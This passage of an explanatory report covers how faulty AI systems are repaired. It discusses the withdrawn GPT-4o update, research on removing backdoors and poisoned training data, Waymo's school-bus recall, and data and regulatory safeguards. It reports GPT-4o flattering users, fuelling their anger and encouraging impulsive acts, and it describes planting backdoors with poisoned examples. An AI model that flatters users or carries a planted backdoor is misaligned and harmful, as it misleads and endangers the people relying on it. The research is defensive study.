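| Switching a function off | An order that reaches every copy of the system | Stops all errors by that function, including unknown ones | The fault itself; users also lose the correct outputs |
| Filtering output | A rule that describes the bad output | Blocks outputs that match the rule | Bad outputs that the rule does not describe |
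| Changing standing instructions | A few sentences of text | Changes a language model's behaviour in every conversation | The fault, whenever the model does not follow the instructions |
| Returning to an earlier version | A stored version without the fault | Undoes the last update | All older faults |
| Editing weights | Knowledge of which weights matter | Changes one fact or weakens one learned pattern | Related errors |
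| Fine-tuning | Good examples and a training run | Teaches better answers | The fault in situations unlike the new examples |
| Unlearning | Some or all of the bad examples | Reduces their influence | The effects of bad examples that nobody found |
| Retraining | Corrected data and the full training time | Produces a new model | The effects of bad examples that nobody found |

The order in which to try repairs depends on testing as well as computing time. An engineer can edit one fact in a language model faster than a company can move hundreds of millions of users back to an earlier version, but the edited model is new and needs testing, while people have already used the earlier one.

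Rolling back to an earlier version of the model works best when the fault is recent. If the fault came from the pretraining data, every version built on the same pretrained model may have it.

In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced a method for editing facts in a language model. It finds the part of the model that contributes most to recalling a fact and changes the weights there, for example so that the model places the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Later tests found that such edits often fail to carry over to related facts, such as which country the tower is in. Editing could therefore correct a false statement about a drug but leave the model giving wrong advice based on that statement.

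### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

OpenAI used two of the quicker repairs in April 2025, after an update made GPT-4o flatter users too much, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The 29 April entry comes from a post by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quoted in Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*.

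| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI starts releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | The release is complete |
| Sunday 27 April | After two days of monitoring, OpenAI concludes that the model is not behaving as intended; late that night it changes the standing instructions |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI starts returning users to the previous version, which takes about 24 hours |
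| Tuesday 29 April | Altman announces that the return is complete for free users, with paid users to follow |
| Friday 2 May | OpenAI publishes its detailed account |

The update combined several changes, including the new reward signal based on users' ratings. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery. In an earlier explanation, quoted in Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

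Before the release, the model did well in automated tests, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. No test measured flattery, and OpenAI had not asked its expert testers to look for it, but some of those testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the users' positive reactions, and later called this the wrong decision. Those reactions were weak evidence because the trial partly measured thumbs-up ratings, which training had rewarded the model for earning.

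OpenAI changed nothing for more than half of the roughly five days between the start of the release and the end of the withdrawal. The new instructions then quickly reduced much of the harm, and the slower return to the previous version removed the faulty weights from use. But anyone who acted on the model's encouragement on the Saturday would have done so before either repair began.

### Tracing a bad output to its training examples

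OpenAI could withdraw the update without knowing which ratings had caused the damage. A developer has to find particular examples before removing them from the training data.

The quickest way to trace a language model's output to its training data is to search the training text for passages that match the output word for word. OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025 for its own open models, searches trillions of tokens within seconds because the institute indexed the text in advance. A doctor could use it to learn that a suspicious claim appears on an unreliable website, perhaps soon enough to affect a decision. But a match does not prove that the page caused the output, since the model may have learned the claim from pages that worded it differently. The search also fails when the output does not resemble the bad training examples behind it, as when models trained on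 insecure code gave violent advice. Outsiders also cannot search the training data if the developer keeps it secret.

#### Influence functions

The most direct way to test whether a training example caused an output is to retrain the model without it. If one training run takes an hour, testing 50,000 examples would take 5.7 years. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining.

During training, each example pulls the weights in the direction that would reduce its own loss. When training ends, these pulls roughly balance. Without example k, the weights would settle somewhere slightly different:

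change in weights ≈ (1/n) · H⁻¹gₖ

Here n is the number of examples, and gₖ is the gradient of the loss on example k, which describes how quickly that loss would rise as each weight increased. H describes the curvature of the average loss, or how sharply it rises as the weights move away from their trained values.

The ten readings that averaged 6, including a mistaken 15, provide a simple test of the formula. The average can be treated as a model with one weight, w, and a loss of ½(w − y)² for each reading y. The gradient for the mistaken reading is 6 − 15 = −9, and H is 1. The formula predicts that removing the reading would change the average by −9/10, from 6 to 5.1. The actual new average is 5. The small error arises because the formula treats the curvature of the total loss as fixed, although it is lower with nine readings than with ten.

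A developer investigating a bad output wants to know how the removal would affect that output. If g_out is the gradient of the loss with the bad answer treated as the label, then

change in loss on the bad answer ≈ (1/n) · g_outᵀH⁻¹gₖ

A large positive number means that the model would have been less likely to give the bad answer without example k.

In a large network, H is too big to calculate exactly. For a model with three billion weights, it would contain nine billion billion numbers, so researchers approximate it. They also need the weights and the whole training set, because every example has its own gradient. An organisation that received only the finished model cannot do this.

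#### Delta-Influence

The approximations often flag the wrong training examples. *Δ-Influence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested a leading approximation on small image models trained on data with planted errors. In one case, it found 17 per cent of the poisoned images, and fewer than one in 100 of the images it flagged were poisoned.

The Delta-Influence method starts with one image that the poisoned model gets wrong. It gives the image a different label, alters it by blurring or rotating it, and recalculates every training example's influence. It repeats this with many alterations. The influence of poisoned examples tends to fall sharply each time, while that of clean examples shows no steady pattern. The method flags the examples whose influence falls after nearly every alteration.

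Li and colleagues tried three kinds of attack on each of two image collections. After they removed the flagged images and retrained, the attack success rate was below 5 per cent in all six cases. The best rival methods did so in three cases. Further training on the remaining images worked about as well as retraining and took less computation.

The method still flags many clean images. In one test, it flagged all 500 poisoned images but also about 3,260 clean ones, so only 13.3 per cent of the images removed were poisoned. Removing the clean images hardly affected the model's average accuracy, but it could create a coverage gap, as a filter for unusual examples could. In another test, starting with ten wrong outputs instead of one raised the share of flagged images that were poisoned from 49 to 67 per cent, but a developer responding to the first known error would not yet have ten.

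### When only some of the bad data has been found

Machine unlearning tries to remove the influence of chosen examples from a trained model. Researchers developed it mainly for privacy. When someone asks a company to delete their data, the company knows which records to remove. A developer who discovers faulty data, however, has usually found only some of it. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) call repairing a model in this situation corrective unlearning.

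Researchers planted a backdoor in a model by poisoning 500 of its 50,000 training photographs. They then removed a random portion of the poisoned photographs and retrained the model from scratch. This did not help unless they had removed at least 80 per cent of them. If a developer found 79 per cent, the other 105 would still be in the training set, and the new model would learn the backdoor from them. In other tests, 100 poisoned photographs were enough to plant the backdoor. This fits Souly's finding that a fixed number of poisoned examples can be enough.

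Mislabelled data behaved differently from the backdoor. Goel and colleagues swapped the labels on half the cats and half the dogs, and the more of these errors they removed, the more retraining helped, because correct labels then outnumbered wrong ones. Of 5,000 cats, 2,500 were labelled "dog", and removing half of those errors leaves 2,500 right labels and 1,250 wrong ones. With the backdoor, no correctly labelled photographs contained the trigger, so there were no correct examples to offset the remaining poison.

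The 80 per cent limit varies with the fault and with which bad examples the developer finds. In one of Li's tests, removing the 19 per cent of poisoned images that Delta-Influence had flagged stopped the attack completely, while removing the other 81 per cent left it fully effective. Later papers still often cite the figure as a general limit. Newatia, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), for example, write in *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* that existing methods get worse rapidly below it.

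#### Methods that need fewer known examples

Selective Synaptic Dampening, one of the methods that Goel and colleagues tested, repairs a model without retraining by shrinking the weights that matter much more for the known bad examples than for the rest of the data. With only 10 per cent of the poisoned photographs identified, it removed the backdoor. But accuracy on other photographs fell by an average of 8.9 percentage points, and the method did not reduce the model's confusion between cats and dogs. The backdoor seemed to depend on a few unusual weights, while the confusion was spread across many.

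Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup (2024), in *Potion*, improved how this method chooses weights and decides how much to shrink them. They tested it with the number of identified poisoned images ranging from one to all of them. On average, it removed 93.7 per cent of the poison's effect, compared with 83.4 per cent for the original method and 40.7 per cent for retraining without the known examples. The average loss of accuracy fell from 5.7 to 1.4 per cent. Editing the weights can work better than retraining when much of the poison remains undiscovered, because retraining on data that still contains it teaches the model the backdoor again.

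Newatia's method, RELOAD, also handled mislabelled data. It compares the gradient for all the training data with the gradient for the data the developer wants to keep. The difference indicates which weights hold the most information about the bad examples. RELOAD resets those weights, then fine-tunes the model on the data the developer is keeping. In a test with 100 poisoned photographs, it worked well when only ten of them had been identified.

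RELOAD took less than eight minutes to make a language model with seven billion weights forget a few invented authors, but this test involved no poisoning. When Newatia and colleagues used it to remove 5 or 10 per cent of the authors instead of 1 per cent, the model became less useful. Their poisoning tests used much smaller image models, so it is unknown whether eight minutes would be enough to remove a backdoor from a language model.

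#### Failures with all the poison identified

Knowing every bad example does not guarantee a successful repair. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) gave several unlearning methods the complete list of poisoned examples and up to a tenth of the original training compute. They tested the methods on an image model and GPT-2, a small language model, with several kinds of poison. No method completely removed the poison in any of these settings.

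One attack was meant to lower an image model's general accuracy. The table shows the results with 750 poisoned photographs out of 50,000.

| Repair, using a tenth of the original training time | Accuracy on clean photographs |
|---|---|
| None | 81.7% |
| Further training on the clean data | 87.7% |
| SCRUB, which alternates between forgetting and relearning | 85.5% |
| Further training of the last layers only | 71.2% |
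| Resetting and retraining the last layers | 49.9% |
| Training the model away from the poisoned examples | 10.0% |
| Training a new model from the beginning | 89.2% |

Three of the repairs damaged the model more than the poison had. The last of them left it guessing among ten possible answers. Training a new model for the same short time gave the best result, so there was little reason to attempt a repair. That advantage may not extend to large language models, which would probably be much weaker after a tenth of their normal training.

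Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest that poisoned examples move a model's weights further than ordinary examples do, so a short repair cannot fully reverse the change. Their results are less encouraging than Li's, although both teams tested one of the same attacks on the same photographs. Differences in training, such as the length of the repair, may explain this. In *MUBox*, Li, Thuraisingham and Wei (2025) compared 23 unlearning methods and found that success against poison depended heavily on the type of attack. A developer who does not know how an attacker poisoned the data therefore cannot tell in advance which method will work.

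### Waymo's school-bus recall

A repair can take weeks even when a company owns every copy of the system and can update them all remotely. In the United States, drivers must generally stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped for such buses and then drove on too early.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the fault to a software release dated 20 August, which the company deployed widely in mid-September. The cars already had a feature for moving out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. The release changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior. As a result, the software sometimes determined that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus and should move. The report does not specify whether training data contributed to the fault.

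Waymo recorded the first known case on 22 September. Its engineers identified the cause in October, and on 30 October a safety committee decided to release a correction outside the normal schedule. The company installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November, finishing eight weeks after the first case. It decided on a formal recall on 2 December and filed the report on 10 December, by which time all 3,067 affected vehicles had the new software. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations related to the fault and no collisions.

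#### Incidents after the repair

NHTSA, the US vehicle safety regulator, published a letter from the Austin school district that listed 19 violations since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week. Five occurred after Waymo assured the district on 5 November that updates were in place. Some of those cars may not have received the correction yet, because installation continued until 17 November. But *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that the district had counted 23 violations by late January and said they had continued after the recall. The violations had become less frequent, although the winter holiday accounts for part of the difference.

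In November, the district had proposed a faster remedy, asking Waymo to stop operating while school buses were running. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reports that Waymo refused. The company argued that its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers, whose violations in Austin had exceeded 10,000 a year. Human drivers in Austin greatly outnumber Waymo's cars, so that comparison would need the number of times each group encountered a school bus. A pause would have prevented Waymo's violations during those hours, whatever their cause, but passengers would have lost the service.

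A later incident had a different cause from the one in the recall report. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus on 12 January 2026 and asked a remote worker whether the bus had active signals. The worker, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. The software correction could not have prevented the worker's mistake. Waymo was also reviewing how its cars recognised buses. Lung and Carlson (2026), in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*, report that it met the district in December to discuss collecting data on different light patterns and conditions.

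In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA wrote in its filing that "a majority" of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). Waymo says it has received no citations since March. NHTSA has not yet reached a conclusion.

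The later incidents show that the repair did not solve the whole problem, but the fact that most incidents came after it does not by itself show that it failed. The total number of incidents is not public. If there were, for example, 15 in the nine weeks before the repair was complete and 25 in the next 50 weeks, the weekly rate would have fallen by 70 per cent. To judge the repair, NHTSA would need to know how many school buses the cars met in each period and what caused each violation.

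### How a hurried repair can introduce a new fault

Waymo's original fault and GPT-4o's flattery both came from updates. In each case, a change that seemed reasonable by itself had a bad effect when combined with something else. A repair is also an update and can fail in the same way, especially if its developers test only whether it fixed the known fault.

A repair can correct every known error and still make a model worse. If a model makes 50 errors in 10,000 cases, and a repair corrects all 50 but causes new errors in 1 per cent of the other cases, the repaired model would pass every test based on the known errors yet make about 100 new ones. Selective Synaptic Dampening carries this kind of risk. Schoepf and colleagues note that it sometimes reduced a model's accuracy by as much as 20 per cent, and that these drops were unpredictable.

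Finding rare new faults takes many tests. To be 95 per cent confident that a repair causes new errors in fewer than one in 1,000 cases, a developer would need about 3,000 varied test cases without a new error. This takes 50 minutes if a computer can run and mark one test a second, but much longer if experts have to judge the answers or a hospital has to wait to learn what happened to its patients. A regulator may also have to approve the changed model, unless it approved that kind of update in advance.

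Developers can reduce the danger of a faulty repair by releasing it to a few users or vehicles first, but the original fault then remains in all the others. Waymo received the last of its 12 citations on 14 November, nine days after it began installing its repair and three days before it finished.

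## Preparations made before the system is needed

Repairs take longer when people must first answer questions they could have settled before the fault appeared. An engineer cannot quickly remove data from a bad source if nobody recorded which examples came from it, and a hospital cannot install a corrected model until it knows whether a regulator has to approve the change. People can also decide in advance where to use a system, because a doctor with two minutes to act cannot work out whether the training data covered the patient's case.

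### Statements of operating conditions

Developers of driverless cars write down the conditions in which a car may drive itself, called its operational design domain. These can include limits on geography, time of day, weather and kinds of road and traffic, according to the engineering standard J3016. Aircraft flight manuals have long set similar limits on speed, weight and altitude. In 2024 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency extended the idea to machine learning in guidance that asks developers to define the operating conditions and then show that their data are complete and representative for those conditions.

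To check this, a developer divides each condition into a few values. Light, for example, might be day, dusk, night with street lamps or night without them. A person or a program tags every recording with its values, and the developer counts the recordings for each value. If a count is too low, the developer can collect more data, simulate the missing cases or remove that condition from the statement.

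This is difficult because conditions occur together. Ten conditions with four values each give only 40 values to check but 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations. Even if all combinations were equally common, a million randomly chosen recordings would miss about 39 per cent of them. Real conditions are far less evenly distributed. Suppose each condition independently takes one common value 70 per cent of the time and each of three rare values 10 per cent of the time.

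| What the developer counts | How many there are | Expected examples of the rarest, in a million recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Single values | 40 | 100,000 |
| Pairs of values | 720 | 10,000 |
| Sets of three values | 7,680 | 1,000 |
| Full combinations of ten values | 1,048,576 | 0.0001 |

The recordings would contain only about 11 per cent of the full combinations, even though a developer who counted single values or pairs would find plenty of examples of each. Because the recorded combinations are the common ones, they would make up about 94 per cent of the cases in use. The other 6 per cent would have no training example.

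Most of these gaps may be harmless. A model that has learned to drive at night and in rain may cope with a rainy night on an unfamiliar kind of road, much as the FourCastNet models partly transferred what they had learned about cyclones from one ocean to another. A gap is dangerous when the model handles each condition well but fails when they coincide. Testers therefore often cover only every pair or every set of three conditions. Covering pairs would not have been enough in Tempe if the classifier's trouble came from the combination of darkness, a pedestrian pushing a bicycle, and a place away from any crossing.

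The count also covers only the listed conditions. Before the San Francisco power cut, a list with entries for weather, light and road type would have shown no gap if it had no entry for a whole district of dark traffic signals. A statement of conditions protects people only if the system or its user can tell, in time to switch to a fallback, that those conditions no longer hold.

Armies could write similar statements. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends that commanders set the time, place and context in which their staff may use AI decision-support software, and prepare their forces to change its settings as conditions change. The counting would be harder than for cars because, as CSET points out, combat data are scarce, and sensor placement and deliberate enemy deception skew them.

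### Records of where the data came from

In May 2025 the US National Security Agency published *AI Data Security*, guidance on protecting training data, with two other American agencies and the cyber security agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It covers poisoning, accidental errors and changes in operational data, and each of its main measures deals with a different fault.

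| Measure | What it helps with | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Record of each item's source and later changes | Finding everything that came from a bad source | Errors from a source that nobody suspects |
| Hash of each file | Files altered after the dataset's makers listed them | Files that were already bad |
| Digital signature on each version | Changes by someone without permission | Mistakes by someone with permission |
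| Documentation of how and why people collected the data | Skewed samples, coverage gaps and use for the wrong purpose | Wrong labels and hidden poison |
| Supplier's certificate | Data already known to be compromised | Poison that the supplier has not found |
| Copying websites at random times, or after a review | Edits timed to come just before a copy | Subtle edits that reviewers accept |
| Using only material that many websites share | Material planted on a few sites | Material planted on many sites |

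A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and almost any change to the file changes the code. If the makers of an image list publish a hash for each picture, anyone who downloads the pictures later can discard those that no longer match. This would stop the attack in which someone buys a lapsed web address and puts up a different picture. The check would also discard a harmless picture that its owner had resized.

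Signatures and hashes show that data have not changed, but they don't detect errors that were already there, such as a mislabelled scan. Requiring agreement between many websites removes rare material along with planted material, which can create a coverage gap. Stories from the Pravda network might also pass this test because they appear on its many sites.

The record of sources shortens correction time the most. Suppose a dataset combines ten million patient records from 200 hospitals, and one hospital turns out to have used a wrong definition of pneumonia between March and June. With good records, an engineer can list every affected example within minutes. Without them, experts would have to re-read samples from all 200 hospitals and would probably miss some of the bad examples. Goel and colleagues found that retraining can fail to remove a backdoor if too many bad examples remain.

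The guidance recommends adding clean data to outnumber a few poisoned examples, but Souly and colleagues later found that extra clean text did not stop their backdoor. The agencies also suggest that a slow change in a model's performance probably comes from a gradual shift in the data it receives, and an abrupt one from an attack. Yet one of their own examples of an innocent shift, a data feed that switches from miles to kilometres, would have an abrupt effect. A backdoor may also cause no visible change until someone uses the trigger.

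The agencies admit that filtering poisoned data out of web-scale datasets is a "best-effort endeavor". They advise organisations not to use web data they cannot check, and to be cautious about models whose developers give no assurances about the training data.

According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, a Pentagon instruction in force since 8 September 2026 requires teams that write software with AI to record the models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test it. If one of those models later proves faulty, the records will show which programs need checking.

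### Approving updates in advance

Correcting a medical device can take an extra step, because the manufacturer may need permission to change a device that a regulator has already approved. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers obtain some of this permission early, through a predetermined change control plan. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Device* (2024) explains that the FDA reviews the plan as part of the original application, and the manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without submitting a new application. The agency first completed its guidance in December 2024 and published the current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the following August.

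Vecchione lists the three parts of a plan in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*. The manufacturer describes the intended changes, explains how it will develop, test and introduce them, and assesses their effects.

In an invented example, a plan for a model that reads chest scans might allow the manufacturer to retrain it on images from new types of scanner. The plan could require a test on 2,000 scans from at least five hospitals, and forbid releasing any version that found fewer than 92 per cent of tumours in any age group. If a hospital reported that the model was missing tumours on a new scanner, the manufacturer might need one night to retrain it and two weeks to test it.

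Without the plan, the manufacturer might also have to wait for a review. The FDA's target for its most common type of device application is 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the manufacturer to answer questions. A group of hospitals that reads 200 scans a day would process 18,000 scans with the faulty model in 90 days. Two weeks is still too long for a patient who needs a diagnosis tonight, but the plan would protect many later patients.

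A plan approved in advance would help only with the kinds of fault that the manufacturer had foreseen. If the model turned out to rely on the letter R in the corner of the image, the best repair might be to crop every image, which a plan that covered only retraining would not allow. The FDA also does not examine each new version before its release, so safety depends on tests that the manufacturer designed before anyone knew what would go wrong. Good tests can still catch a hurried repair that causes new errors elsewhere, which is why the example's separate requirement for each age group is useful.

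### The European Union's rules

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, makes some of these preparations compulsory for systems it classifies as high-risk, including those that decide the priority of emergency patients. Article 10 requires developers to use data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the system's purpose. They must look for gaps and harmful biases in the data and account for the places and settings where people will use the system. Article 15 requires suitable measures against data poisoning and against tampering with pretrained components. If a system continues to learn while in use, its developers must also limit the risk that its biased output will influence its later training.

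Together, the two articles cover wrong labels, skewed samples, coverage gaps and poisoned data. Neither sets numerical limits, such as how many wrong labels are acceptable or how many of a million combinations of conditions a dataset should contain. Technical standards are supposed to supply these details, and delays in writing them were a major reason for postponing the rules.

Most of the high-risk duties were due to apply in August 2026, and those for AI built into products with their own EU safety rules in August 2027. An amendment in July 2026 moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. This gives developers more time to prepare, but patients have to wait another 16 months before the Act requires a triage system to meet Article 10. Other laws, such as those on medical devices and liability, can apply in the meantime.

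The EU AI Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It will require the developer of a system for sorting emergency calls to examine its training data for gaps, but not the developer of a targeting system. EU lawmakers excluded military systems partly because member states are responsible for their own national security, and they considered international law more suitable for regulating military AI. A developer who also sells a military system for civilian use must follow the Act for that use.

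Because of this exclusion, European armed forces do not have to follow Articles 10 and 15 either, so comparing the Act with the Pentagon's policy mainly compares civilian rules with military ones.

### Faster adoption and fewer testers in the US military

Article 10 requires a developer to examine the data before a system goes into use. The Pentagon's recent policy instead puts the burden on anyone who wants to slow a system's adoption. In its January 2026 AI strategy, the Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration now calls the Pentagon, argues that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to make the newest commercial models available to the armed forces within 30 days of public release, and to treat this as a main criterion when buying them.

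The strategy also calls for removing "blockers" in several areas, including testing and certification, and sets up a board that can waive any requirement not contained in law. The wording could mean either that testing is itself a blocker or that obstacles slowing it down should be removed. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes a speech in which Hegseth repeated the point, saying that such barriers are "now treated as operational risks".

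A system for delivering new models within 30 days could also deliver repairs quickly, which would help a unit that otherwise had to keep the model it set out with. But each new model has its own faults, and test results for the old one may not apply to it. A hospital that needed six weeks of use to detect a bias, as in the earlier example, would never collect enough cases from any one model if it replaced the model every month.

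#### The weapons-testing office

Fast adoption requires enough people to test new systems. In May 2025, Hegseth cut the office that independently oversees U.S. weapons testing to 30 civilian and at most 15 military staff. In the order, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (Department of Defense, 2025), he justified the cut by citing redundant work that slowed weapons delivery, and promised savings of more than $300 million a year.

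The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) that the changes had streamlined some processes but reduced the testing office's capacity for oversight. The testing office's staff told GAO that they had to oversee more programmes, sometimes in areas they did not know well, and that the risk of delivering weapons with undocumented weaknesses had increased. The end of a support contract also disrupted their access to test data for about two months.

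According to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026), the office had 126 civilian posts before the cuts, 106 of them filled. The number of programmes it oversees fell by a much smaller proportion than its posts, from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025, so the average rose from about two programmes per civilian post to nearly six. The office has since regained some posts. A breakdown by area in GAO's report adds up to 45 posts in January 2026, but it may leave some out, since it gives only 89 before the cuts.

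Many of the fastest projects are not on the office's list. In a letter to Hegseth published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026), two members of Congress cite GAO's finding that the office oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 projects on one fast-track route in February 2026. They also object to the removal of the office's public annual reports from its website, a removal Terrill (2026) describes in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*. Without these reports, outsiders will find it harder to learn which weaknesses testers have found.

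GAO's audit covered weapons in general, only some of which use AI. The audit is evidence that fewer people are checking, but it doesn't show that any AI system has failed as a result.

#### Oversight of AI projects

A separate GAO report from October 2026 dealt with AI directly. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that the division responsible for the Pentagon's AI principles had filled three of its ten posts, and that 29 of the 64 tasks in its plan were unfinished in April. A council meant to help parts of the Pentagon share solutions did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations to address staffing and give the council a charter.

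GAO also questioned officials from ten of the more than 300 AI projects. Six said their teams had identified risks in using the system in the field, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system once it was in use. Ten projects are too few to estimate how many of the more than 300 lack monitoring, and some were at an early stage. But without monitoring, a team may never notice a fault and so never begin to correct it.

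Testing remains part of the Pentagon's plans. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* describes a September 2026 memorandum that orders a new way of buying autonomous systems, with an emphasis on "rapid testing and fielding". In response to GAO's December 2025 recommendations, the department also planned to revise its weapons testing policies by the end of 2026.

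A policy on drone defences shows how reusing tests could save time. According to *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, an official announcement republished in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, the armed services must not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates a new risk. Like the FDA's plans, this avoids a second review of something already approved. But the FDA requires a manufacturer to describe future changes and the tests for them beforehand. Without such a description, officials have to judge each change as it comes, and an update to a model's weights can alter its behaviour even if the sensors, weapon and purpose stay the same.

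### How long to wait before using a system

The drone policy reasonably requires officials to treat delay as a risk. A base without a working defence may lose people to an attack that an imperfect system would have stopped. The methods a new system would replace also produce errors, such as the outdated database entry behind the Minab strike.

Stanley (2026) made the official case for faster AI adoption in testimony to the House Armed Services Committee. Stanley argued that Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran, was proving the power of AI, and that the remaining question was how to extend it to more than three million users. Success in a campaign shows that the tools are useful overall, but not how often they fail on rare kinds of target.

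Whether testing is worth the delay depends partly on how quickly people would notice and correct a fault. Suppose a new medical system would save two lives a month if it worked properly, but has a 10 per cent chance of a hidden fault that would cause ten deaths a month. Three months of testing would find any such fault. Waiting for the tests would mean failing to save an expected 0.9 × 2 × 3 = 5.4 lives. Using the system at once would cause an expected 0.1 × 10 = 1 death for each month the fault remained.

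On these numbers, a hospital that could find and correct the fault in two months should start using the system immediately, while one that would take a year should test it first. Good monitoring, records of data sources and approved update plans shorten that time, so they strengthen the case for starting immediately. The case is weakest for models with biases or backdoors, which people may use for years without noticing anything wrong.

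A statement of operating conditions can help avoid part of this choice. If the fault affected only the 6 per cent of cases with no training example, the hospital could use the system for the other 94 per cent straight away while testers worked on the rest. It would keep nearly all the benefit, provided the benefits were spread evenly over all cases. Limiting use in this way would not help with a fault in the data for common cases, such as labels that missed 30 per cent of tumours.

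Such limits are harder to keep in war. A hospital can send an unusual patient to a doctor, but an enemy who learned that a defence system was not approved for fog could attack in fog. Commanders would then have to choose between an untested system and whatever they used before it. CSET's advice to train operators and regularly recertify units would at least prepare them for that choice, though it takes time and staff that a faster programme may not have.

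For nuclear decisions, the calculation above does not support starting early, because a single error could do irreversible harm and leave no time to correct it. There are also no recordings of real attacks to check against a list of conditions. The Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, which the Dutch government set up, proposes a fixed limit instead of a test. In the foreword to *Responsible by Design* (2025), the commission's chair, Byung-se Yun, calls for "redlines" on AI involvement in nuclear decision-making.
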